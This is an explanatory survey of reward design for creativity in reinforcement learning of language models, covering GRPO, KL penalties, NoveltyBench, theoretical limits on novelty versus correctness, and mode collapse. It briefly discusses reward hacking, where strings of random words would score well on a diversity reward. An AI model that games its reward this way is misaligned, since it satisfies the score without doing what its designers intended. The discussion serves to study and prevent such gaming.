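# Reward design for creativity in reinforcement learning: balancing novelty and correctness

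## What a reward for creative work has to score

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring the actions it tries. A rule assigns each action a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model, an action is a piece of text, such as a proof, a program or a poem. Developers usually apply reinforcement learning after the model has learned to predict text, to make it more likely to give answers that are right or that people like.

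Reward design means choosing the rule that scores a model's output. This is easy for arithmetic, because an answer only has to be correct. Creative work is harder to score because a story or a scientific hypothesis has to be both good and different from what already exists. A model can improve at one of these while getting worse at the other.

### Original and effective

Runco and Jaeger (2012) stated what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham, 2023, *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Effectiveness covers whatever makes a thing good for its purpose, and other writers say useful, fitting or valuable. The definition includes it to exclude things that are original but worthless. Kant had already remarked that "there can be original nonsense", which the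 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites as an early version of the same idea.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden describes creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". An idea can surprise because it was unlikely, because nobody had noticed that a familiar style allowed it, or because it had seemed impossible. People who build and test rewards tend to treat surprise as part of either novelty or value. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, list it among the components of quality, while Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, treat the improbability of a text as its originality.

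Boden also separates two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has ever had it before. For example, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* is P-creative if she compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, even though Shakespeare used the image first. P-creativity is the more basic notion because every H-creative idea is also P-creative.

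This distinction determines what can be measured in a machine. Showing that a story is new in history would require a record of every story, while showing that it is new for a particular model requires only a record of what that model has written. Albalak and colleagues therefore study P-creativity, though they accept that H-creativity can be tested in a few areas, such as open conjectures in mathematics. They also argue that the two senses are merging because large models have absorbed so much of what people know, but this seems premature. During training, they compare each answer with eight earlier answers to the same prompt, and a plot missing from those eight could still have appeared many times in the model's training data.

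A designer of rewards can hardly drop the value condition, because a reward for newness alone gives high scores to random letters. Some philosophers would drop it altogether. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too fast to torture them, and think it may be creative even though it is no good even as a torture device. Abraham has a different complaint, that outside judges of a product cannot stand in for the experience of the person who made it. This matters less for reward design than for psychology, since a reward is by construction an outside judgement.

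### Eight stories about a girl and her dog

"New" still needs a clear definition. If we ask a model for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog and sample eight answers, the dog might get lost and find its way home in all eight, with only the breed and the girl's name changing. That set has almost no diversity, meaning that its answers barely differ from one another.

After training, the model might write eight more stories, all narrated by an old dog that has outlived the girl. Diversity would be as low as before, but each story would have high deviation, meaning that it is far from the usual answers of the reference model, a frozen copy of the original model. Eight stories could also have high diversity and low deviation. They might cover a lost dog, a new puppy, a dog show and a rescue from a river, which are quite different from one another but are all subjects the reference model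 often writes about.

Novelty is how much an output differs from a comparison set, and the term means very little unless that set is stated. Deviation is the kind of novelty measured against the reference model's answers.

Models can deviate to a similar degree and still differ widely in diversity. Albalak and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with rewards for quality, diversity and deviation, using a different measure of diversity for each copy. On a scale of 100, the two scored 24.7 and 25.6 for deviation, but one scored 18.0 for diversity and the other 34.0. Their definitions also keep the two properties separate. An answer is creative if it deviates and is good, while a system is creative if it reliably gives such answers and those answers differ from one another.

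### What a program can check and what a model must estimate

Effectiveness also comes in different kinds, depending on who or what can establish it. For some tasks, a program called a verifier can do so by comparing a final answer with the known one, running a test suite, or checking a proof line by line. The property it checks is correctness. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a verifier for competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

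Verifiers are less likely than most scoring methods to penalize a correct answer for being unusual. Older code benchmarks compared a program's text with a reference solution, so unusual programs lost points even if they worked. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead counted any program that passed its unit tests as correct, because text matching cannot account for the huge number of programs that do the same job.

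No program can check a story for correctness, so the reward uses a graded estimate of quality instead. This estimate can come from a reward model, which has learned from human preferences to predict how good an answer is, or from a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade answers. Albalak and colleagues evaluate their models with a judge that scores every answer on six general criteria, including coherence and conciseness, and then on one to three criteria specific to the prompt. For the story about the girl and her dog, the specific criteria are emotional resonance and narrative economy.

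Estimates of this kind are sometimes wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that about 20% of the labels are incorrect in one carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning, a subject where labeling should be easy. A further worry for creative work is that a reward model learns from answers people compared in the past, so its estimates are least supported by evidence when an answer is unlike any of those.

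### From scores to training

The algorithm behind most of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model in training is the policy: for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, scores each to get rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

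An answer that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely, while answers below the average become less likely. A clipping rule limits how much changing any probability can improve the training objective in one update. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO uses the group's average instead.

Suppose a verifier passes two of eight answers. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one answer passes, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, even if seven of the answers are copies and the eighth is a previously unknown proof.

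Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that doing so gives extra weight to prompts where the answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Removing the division corrects that bias but gives less weight to a rare success on a hard problem. Li and colleagues remove it because it amplifies noise when rewards are graded.

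Training also needs a brake, and the usual one is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the reference model. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

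The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strong the penalty is. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. Franceschelli and Musolesi ran their creative tasks once with $\beta$ at 0.05 and once with no penalty.

The penalty is larger when the policy moves to a rare answer than when it narrows to a common one. If the reference model gives an answer half the time and the policy comes to give it every time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7. If the policy instead settles on an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9, which is ten times as large. For creative work, one would want the larger penalty to fall on narrowing to a common answer.

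The penalty does offer some protection against reward hacking, which is scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers meant it to encourage. If the reward favors answers that differ from one another, eight strings of random words will score very well. The reference model assigns such strings tiny probabilities, so they incur a large penalty.

### Pass rates and NoveltyBench

Where a verifier exists, the usual measures of the result are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ is. Drawing just $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate. The 2021 code paper therefore drew $n = 200$ per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed the chance that a random $k$ of them would include a success:

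$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 correct answers out of 200, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 41%. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation, states that at $k = 1$ the pass@$k$ formula is the share of correct answers.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@k partly reflects how varied a model's answers are. A model that always solves the same half of a test and never the other half scores 50% on both pass@1 and pass@8. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem has a lower pass@1, but its pass@8 is 94%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) therefore treats pass@k as the share of problems a model can potentially solve. Training on correctness alone often raises pass@1 while pass@k stalls or falls, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Li and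 colleagues report pass@k as a measure of diversity, but it is an indirect one, because eight copies of one correct proof score the same as eight different correct proofs.

The common test for open-ended prompts is *NoveltyBench*, a set of 1,100 requests that a group of people would answer in many different ways. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 of them and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They count two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names doesn't count as different. They use a classifier to judge this. Its agreement with human labels on held-out pairs is 79% in the paper's main text but 71% in the appendix, so small differences in the results are not very reliable.

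The benchmark reports the number of distinct answers in a sample, usually of ten, and a utility score that also counts quality. Repeated answers add nothing to the utility score, and later answers count for less because the benchmark assumes an 80% chance that the user will ask for another after each one. Ten different answers that each rate 8 out of 10 have a utility of 8, while ten copies of one such answer have a utility of about 1.8.

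Language models do badly on this because of mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on a few near-identical answers. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times for the best car of 2023, and it answered the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time, while eight people named eight different cars. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o suggested "Silver Mist", with varying spelling, in three tries out of five, while people suggested Oolong, Teazle and Greg. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten. Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, but Albalak and colleagues found much the same in Qwen3-8B in 2026, when 64 samples gave about 18 distinct answers.

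More variety did not guarantee higher utility. The small Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.74 distinct answers in ten, more than any of the other 19 models, but its utility was 2.81, against 3.27 for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that people don't always want variety, since a user may prefer the same car recommendation each time, and medical or legal advice should be consistent. They found that three large models roughly matched the human writers' diversity when shown their earlier answers and told to give a different one, so the models could produce answers that plain sampling seldom reached.

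### One number for two demands

A reward could in principle shift those probabilities, but GRPO limits what it can express. Each answer gets one reward, so a designer has to combine originality and effectiveness into a single number. As *FIPO* (2026) stresses, every token in the answer then shares one advantage, so training makes a fresh premise and a botched ending in the same answer either both more likely or both less likely.

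Suppose a group contains three stories, each scored from 0 to 1 for quality and for novelty. A polished retelling of the lost dog story scores 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for novelty, an incoherent experiment scores 0.1 and 0.9, and a decent story with a fairly fresh idea scores 0.5 and 0.5. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, all three stories get 1.0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, object to sums on similar grounds. Their example is an airplane made of cinderblocks, which a sum would rate highly for its originality alone.

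An answer's novelty also changes during training. Reinforcing a story doesn't change its quality, but it makes the story more common and so more like the model's other answers. Albalak and colleagues call this the creative paradox. Measuring novelty against a frozen reference model keeps the score steady but doesn't solve the problem, because the policy could tell the same unusual story every time and still be rewarded for deviating from the reference. The reward has to combine quality and novelty in a single number, even though training on it makes the rewarded answers less novel.

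## Is the conflict between novelty and correctness unavoidable?

A better reward might resolve the conflict between novelty and correctness, or the conflict might reflect a limit that no reward can overcome. Several researchers have tried to prove such a limit exists, but their results depend heavily on how they define novelty. One of the strongest results applies only to a system that gets no information about which strings are wrong.

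### The most novelty available at a given quality

*Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (Varshney, 2019) studies combinatorial creativity, Boden's term for combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Recipes are a convenient example because a cook can invent a dish from existing ingredients. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) treats a dish as an unordered list of ingredients and looks for dishes that score well on both novelty and pleasantness.

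Both papers measure novelty as Bayesian surprise, which is how much a new work changes an observer's picture of what exists. The observer starts with an inspiration set, meaning the works already known. Let $P(x)$ be the share of that set taken up by works of kind $x$, and let $P'$ be the shares after adding a new work $a$. The surprise is the relative entropy between the two, which is the same kind of divergence as in the KL penalty:

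$$S(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P') = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{P'(x)}$$

Suppose a cook knows 100 dishes and classifies them only by main ingredient. If 50 of them use chicken, another chicken dish has a surprise of about 0.00005. A dish based on an ingredient the cook has never used has a surprise of about 0.01, or 200 times as much. For a cook who knows 1,000 dishes, the surprise of the same new ingredient is only 0.001. This fits Varshney's finding that the limit depends directly on the maturity of a field, since one new work changes a long tradition less than a short one.

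The score depends on the observer, so a dish can be novel to one cook and familiar to another. It also depends on how the observer treats things they have never seen. If $P$ and $P'$ swap places in the formula, a new ingredient has infinite surprise unless the cook had already assigned some probability to unknown ingredients. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* calls the handling of unseen elements critical because the aim is to make something completely new.

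Varshney's limit resembles the capacity-cost relationship in information theory, which gives the most information a noisy channel can carry on a given budget, such as a budget of transmitter power. The creative version gives the most novelty available at a given level of quality. In simplified form, if $p$ is a system's distribution over possible works and $Q$ is their quality, the limit is

$$N(q) = \max_{p \,:\, \mathbb{E}_p[Q(a)] \,\ge\, q} \ \mathbb{E}_p[S(a)]$$

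Raising the required quality $q$ rules out some distributions and never adds any, so $N(q)$ can only stay level or fall. This holds for any measure of novelty and any system, human or machine.

However, the limit applies only to a system that is already doing as well as possible. The three stories discussed earlier scored 0.9 for quality and 0.1 for novelty, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. If these were the only possible stories, an average quality of 0.7 would allow an average novelty of at most 0.3. If a story that scored 0.8 on both were also possible, the maximum average novelty at that quality would rise to just over 0.8. A model that had never found this story would seem to face a strict trade-off, even though it could improve both scores at once.

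The theorem therefore doesn't show how close any real system is to the limit. A University of Illinois description of Varshney's project compares the limits on creativity to the limits thermodynamics sets for engines. It lists how far particular systems are from the creativity limits as a topic still to be studied.

The result also covers only new combinations of existing elements, so it leaves out what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field, as non-Euclidean geometry did. Varshney extends the result to diverse audiences and to cases where quality has to be estimated from samples, as it is with a reward model. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe it as a limit on Bayesian surprise in particular, and other measures can behave differently. For example, surprisal, $-\log p(a)$, scores a work by its improbability alone, so it does not shrink as a field grows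 if the work stays equally improbable.

*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion with a counting argument. If $N$ candidate works face several independent requirements, and a fraction $p_i$ of them pass requirement $i$, then about $N \prod_i p_i$ pass them all. With four requirements that a fifth of the candidates each pass, the share that passes all four is $0.2^4 = 0.0016$, or 16 in every 10,000. According to this argument, a work that meets more requirements will also be more surprising because such works are rarer.

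Adding requirements can make correct answers more novel when the requirements rule out the cliché. For example, requiring a detective story's solution to fit every clue may exclude the usual culprit. But an answer can be rare among all candidates and still be familiar. Only one whole number from 0 to 999 equals 17 × 24, but nobody finds the answer, 408, original. Extra requirements also leave fewer answers to choose from, which limits the diversity of a set even when each answer in it is rare.

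### A claimed ceiling of 0.25

In 2025 the creativity researcher David Cropley proposed a much stricter limit that applies to language models in particular. These models write by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Cropley treats a probable word as effective, because it suits the context, and an improbable word as novel. If a word's effectiveness is $x$, its novelty is then $1 - x$, and its creativity is the product:

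$$C(x) = x(1-x)$$

The product $x(1 - x)$ is largest at $x = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25, so a language model could never score above 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A word with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 scores only 0.09.

The ceiling of 0.25 comes entirely from the assumption that the effectiveness and novelty scores add up to 1, because the product of two such numbers is at most 0.25. The formula would put the same cap on human writing scored this way. To show that models are limited and people are not, Cropley would need a separate reason to think that effectiveness and novelty are opposites only in machines.

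A word's probability is also a poor guide to the usefulness of a whole work. If every word in a 200-word text has a probability of 0.9, each word is highly effective and barely novel by Cropley's measure. But the probability of the whole text is $0.9^{200}$, which is less than one in a billion, so the same measure makes the text almost perfectly novel and almost useless. Both results would be the same whether the text was good or bad.

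Where a verifier exists, an output can be fully correct even when it is very improbable. If a reference model finds a valid proof once in a thousand tries, the proof's probability is 0.001, but a proof checker still gives it a correctness score of 1. Its novelty, defined as one minus its probability, is 0.999. The product of the two scores is also 0.999, about four times the supposed maximum of 0.25.

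AI systems produced real cases of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's July 2026 report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that experts had reviewed for two years. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, working with one researcher. In November, Anthropic published four papers of a model's results on lattice cryptography, with proofs checked in the formal language Lean, as The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. In mathematics, AI-assisted searches between August and November raised the record rank of an elliptic curve, a measure of how rich its rational solutions are, from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. These results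 are both correct and new in history, so a scale that rates them at 0.25 or less does not measure creativity.

Such results don't necessarily refute Cropley's formula, because they come from long searches with tools and human help, while the formula describes the choice of a single word. But a formula about single-word choices doesn't support the claim about what language models can produce, since developers increasingly use them in systems that draft, check and revise.

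### Covering every valid answer

A separate body of theory concerns whether a system can always be right and still be able to produce everything that is right. It builds on language generation in the limit, a model that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this model, a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all the true statements or all the working programs of some kind. The generator is given the candidate languages and a growing list of examples from one of them, the target. Without being told which language is the target, it must produce valid strings that are not among the examples.

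Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that this is possible for every countable collection of candidates, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. After some finite time, their generator makes no more errors. However, it achieves this by producing a narrower and narrower part of the target language, and they left open whether a better method could avoid this narrowing.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class can have both consistency and breadth. The class includes models that predict one token at a time. A generator is consistent if, as the number of examples grows, the chance that it can output anything invalid or already seen falls to zero. It has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen valid string rises to one. To have both, its possible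 outputs must end up being exactly the unseen valid strings.

Suppose, for example, that the first candidate language contains only powers of 2. The second contains every number made by multiplying 2s and 3s, the third also allows 5s, and so on through the primes, while one last candidate contains all the positive whole numbers. If a generator has seen only products of 2s and 3s, those examples don't determine whether 5 is valid. If it can output 5, it may be wrong, and if it can't, it may lack breadth. Once 5 appears among the examples, the same problem arises with 7, then 11, and so on for every later prime.

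A generator whose possible outputs match the target language exactly has in effect identified that language, and E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that no method can do this for most collections of languages. Producing some valid strings is much easier because the generator can keep to strings that are valid in every language it has not ruled out.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are possible together for every countable collection if the generator also sees negative examples, which are strings labeled as invalid. In the example, learning that 5 is invalid rules out every candidate that contains it, which leaves only the first two. Seeing a single 3 among the valid examples then identifies the correct one. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after initial training could help language models in the same way. A verifier gives this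 kind of feedback when it marks an answer wrong.

This is encouraging for reward design, but breadth in the theorem is a weak property. It depends only on which strings a generator can output, not how often it outputs them. A model that gives one answer 99.9% of the time still has breadth if every other valid answer has a nonzero probability, but *NoveltyBench* would record severe mode collapse. The theorem also assumes unlimited examples, and it does not show that GRPO or any other practical method finds the generator it guarantees.

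### How much a few errors can buy

Kleinberg and Fan Wei later relaxed the demand for breadth. They put all strings in a fixed order, with simpler or more plausible ones first, and asked what share of the target language a generator covers as one goes down the list. For any countable collection of languages, their method eventually stops making errors and still covers half of the target. Half is the best possible, because strings already shown as examples do not count and the examples can make up the other half. Avoiding errors is therefore compatible with a great deal of variety, as long as the generator is not required to produce every string.

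Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) added deadlines in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*. A string counts only if the generator produces it by its deadline, which is earlier for strings nearer the top of the list. Under this rule, for some collections of languages, any generator that eventually stops making errors can end up with zero coverage, however generous the deadlines.

The number example is a collection of this kind. If the examples are all powers of 2 for a very long time, a generator that must stop making errors has to restrict its output to powers of 2 in case the language contains nothing else. If the language turns out to be all the whole numbers, the generator has missed the deadlines for 3, 5, 6, 7 and nearly every number after them.

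Ganju and colleagues show that occasional guesses solve the problem. Their generator never stops making errors, but the share of its outputs that are wrong falls to zero, and it covers half the target on time. This works if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's position in the list. Suppose the $i$-th valid string is due by step $i^2$. The generator then has a million steps to cover the first thousand valid strings, so it could spend a few thousand on guesses and still be right more than 99% of the time. If each deadline instead came only ten steps after the last, guesses would have to remain a fixed share of the output, and the error rate could not fall to zero.

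The error rate must also stay well above $D^{-1}(t)/t$ as $t$ grows, where $D^{-1}(t)$ is the position of the first string whose deadline has not passed by step $t$. With deadlines of $i^2$, the total number of errors must grow faster than $\sqrt{t}$. This is a reason to tolerate some failures during exploration in creative work, since a system that has to be right every time cannot try things whose validity is still unknown.

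Allowing more errors does not always increase variety, however. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study uncountable collections, which have too many candidates to number in a list. For some of these collections, generation is impossible with finitely many errors but possible with infinitely many, even if the error rate falls to zero. But they also construct a collection where a generator can avoid errors after some point but can cover only a vanishing share of the target, and no error rate, however high, improves its coverage.

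They also point out that a generator allowed to repeat itself can keep its error rate low by giving the same correct string again and again. If 9,900 of 10,000 outputs are copies of one correct answer and the other 100 are different wrong ones, the error rate is 1%, but 100 of the 101 distinct answers are wrong. A reward based on the share of correct outputs has the same flaw.

### Small models on a graph, large models on whales

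The theorems concern what is possible, while Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, looked for a trade-off in trained models. In their original experiments, a model had to connect concepts by writing a path through a graph, a network of nodes joined by labeled links. Each constraint either required or forbade certain labels in the path. A path had utility if it was valid and met the constraints. Novelty was a matter of degree, and Schapiro and colleagues divided it by the average novelty of one-step paths under the same number of constraints, so that they could compare results across different numbers of constraints.

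The researchers trained models of about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters with the same basic design as GPT-2, an early language model. At all three sizes, novelty fell as constraints were added, and the larger models showed no better trade-off than the smaller ones. This is the opposite of what the counting argument in *Calibrated Surprise* would suggest. Size did change the kinds of errors. Models at the two smaller sizes mostly failed by inventing nodes or links. At 100 million parameters, these inventions were much rarer, and logically invalid paths were almost as common as they were.

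Schapiro and colleagues take the persistence of the trade-off as a sign that it is fundamental to today's language models. Their experiment is too limited to support that, because the data were synthetic and the largest model was a tiny fraction of the size of current ones, as they acknowledge. The result also has more than one possible explanation. Each extra constraint removes some paths, so the most novel valid path may have become less novel, as in Varshney's limit. Or the models may have missed novel valid paths that remained, perhaps because all three sizes learned in the same way. Comparing each model's paths with the most novel valid path at each level would help distinguish these explanations.

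The latest version of the paper replaces the graph experiments with KOMBINE, a benchmark in which existing models must find connections between unrelated things. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 compared barnacles on a whale's skin to dust mites in a mattress cover. It then used the vacuum cleaner as a model to generate the idea of a drone that cleans barnacles off whales.

Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models and 75 people, and found that the models that made more valid connections also scored higher for surprise. When linking two things through a chain of facts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4 for utility and 52.1 for surprise, while the much weaker Phi-4 scored 33.5 and 21.7. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, earned 55.2% of the maximum score, while the people, who were not chosen for creative skill, averaged 13.7%.

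The stronger model scored higher on both surprise and utility, which counts against the idea that improving one must worsen the other. But both models' surprise scores are about two-thirds of their utility scores, as one would expect if invalid connections earned no points for surprise. In that case, the two scores would rise together almost automatically. The results also compare different models, so they cannot show whether pushing a single model to be more surprising would cause it to make more mistakes.

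### Conflicts that come from the task and conflicts that come from the method

The conflict is unavoidable when a system must give more different answers than the problem has valid ones. If a problem has exactly three valid proofs and someone asks for eight different ones, at least five must be wrong. If it has only one valid answer, any different answer is wrong. Missing information also makes the conflict unavoidable, because a system that cannot find out whether an unusual answer is valid must either risk an error or leave the answer out.

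Other conflicts come from the way people use a model. To get more variety, people often raise the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely to be chosen. Schapiro and colleagues report that Max Peeperkorn and colleagues found in 2024 that stories generated at higher temperatures were slightly more novel and less coherent. Some loss of coherence is expected because a higher temperature favors good and bad improbable words alike, but this doesn't mean that more original stories have to be less coherent. Showing a model its earlier answers and asking for a different one, as in the *NoveltyBench* experiments, is a more selective method.

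When a problem has several right answers, a policy can vary its answers without losing any of a verifier's reward. Suppose one policy chooses among three valid proofs with equal probability and another gives the same proof every time. Both earn the maximum reward, but the first policy is more diverse. Since the reward doesn't favor the second policy, if training on correctness still produces it, the cause must be how training shifts probability among equally correct answers.

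## What happens when only correctness is rewarded

Ties like the one between the two policies with three valid proofs are a general feature of rewards that are either 0 or 1. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies achieve the maximum reward whenever a problem has more than one right answer.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that every optimal policy gives a single answer, but its proof shows only that some optimal policy does. The explanation for repetition therefore has to include the KL penalty and how training moves probability around.

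### What the KL penalty selects

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the tie disappears and there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, we can rewrite the training objective for any policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

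Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

The best policy therefore multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Two correct answers with equal rewards get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Suppose a reference model answers a problem with a common correct proof 60% of the time and a rare correct proof 6% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. The common proof stays ten times as likely as the rare one. With a verifier's reward of 0 or 1 and $\beta$ at 0.02, the wrong answers practically vanish, and the two proofs end up with 91% and 9% of the probability.

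This ideal training would even raise the chance of seeing the rare proof at least once in eight samples from 39% to 53%, because the policy would no longer produce wrong answers.

A small difference in reward changes the result substantially. Suppose the common proof scores 0.1 more than the rare one. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.02} = e^5$, or about 148. The common proof becomes almost 1,500 times as likely as the rare one, and the chance of seeing the rare proof in eight samples falls to about 0.5%.

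A verifier that gives a reward of only 0 or 1 scores two correct proofs the same, but a reward model or a small bonus for short answers or tidy formatting can score them differently. In creative work the reward is usually a graded estimate of quality, so two good answers seldom score exactly the same. If a reward model scores familiar stories slightly higher, the best policy under this objective will produce almost nothing else.

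If the rare proof scored 0.1 more, it would end up with about 94% of the probability, and a bonus of 0.046 would make the two proofs equally likely. A larger $\beta$ makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps. With the $\beta$ of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the two proofs' probabilities by about 12 instead of 148.

Changing the form of the penalty helps only a little. The forward KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, swaps the two distributions and so penalizes a policy for abandoning answers that the reference model gives. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the best-scoring strategy still takes nearly all the probability once the reward gap is large enough relative to $\beta$. If that strategy starts at 60% and every alternative scores at least 0.1 less, it ends up with at least 92% when $\beta$ is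 0.02. An alternative that started at 6% would keep about 1%, compared with 0.07% under the usual penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome.

### How little the penalty pays for variety

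Even when correct answers score the same, the penalty only weakly favors keeping more than one. In the example, a policy that gives only the common proof has a divergence of $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51, from the reference model, while one that keeps both proofs in their original proportions has a divergence of $\log(1/0.66)$, or 0.42. The difference of about 0.095, multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.02, is 0.0019, so the varied policy loses its advantage if it makes two more mistakes per thousand answers.

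Dymetman argues that a varied policy will probably make more mistakes than one that repeats a single answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and to repeat a single proof it only has to learn one next token at each step. To produce either of two proofs, it has to keep every later step consistent with the proof it started, or it will begin one and finish the other. A given model also cannot exactly reproduce the structure of some sets of correct answers. When $\beta$ is small, the tiny gain in accuracy from repeating one answer outweighs the penalty for dropping the others. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

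A toy experiment illustrates this. The possible outputs were the 27 sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched, as in nine of them. Dymetman restricted the policy to choosing each token based only on the one before it, so it had no direct access to the first token when it chose the last. There was no sampling noise, because 27 sequences are few enough to compute every quantity exactly.

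In the main run, the reference model was correct about 35% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on three sequences: 000, 111 and 222. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight different reference models. At a $\beta$ of 0.02, the share of correct outputs averaged 0.996, but entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability, averaged only 0.23. Entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same output and about 2.2 for one that gives nine outputs equally often. In the main run, the reference model's correct answers, kept in their original proportions, had an entropy of about 2.0.

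The restriction on the policy explains only part of this collapse. A policy that sees only the previous token can produce three different sequences, one for each middle token, and still be fully correct. The KL penalty is lower when the policy keeps all three than when it keeps only one, so the training path must have caused the final narrowing from three sequences to one. Dymetman found a similar problem with an unrestricted policy, which could have represented the ideal mixture but still collapsed at small values of $\beta$. Starting from a solution trained with a moderate $\beta$ reduced the collapse substantially, which suggests that lowering the penalty gradually may preserve more variety.

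Dymetman also used the forward KL divergence to fit the restricted policy directly to the full distribution of correct answers. This preserved much more of the variety, but only 43% of the outputs were correct on average. A policy this limited cannot both cover all nine correct sequences and be reliably correct.

### Winner-takes-all, drift and equalization

The best policy tells us where training would end if it worked perfectly. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, study the route instead, using equations for how the probabilities change during training. For two correct answers $a$ and $b$ with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, they derive

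$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (\phi_a - \phi_b) - \varepsilon\,\log\frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

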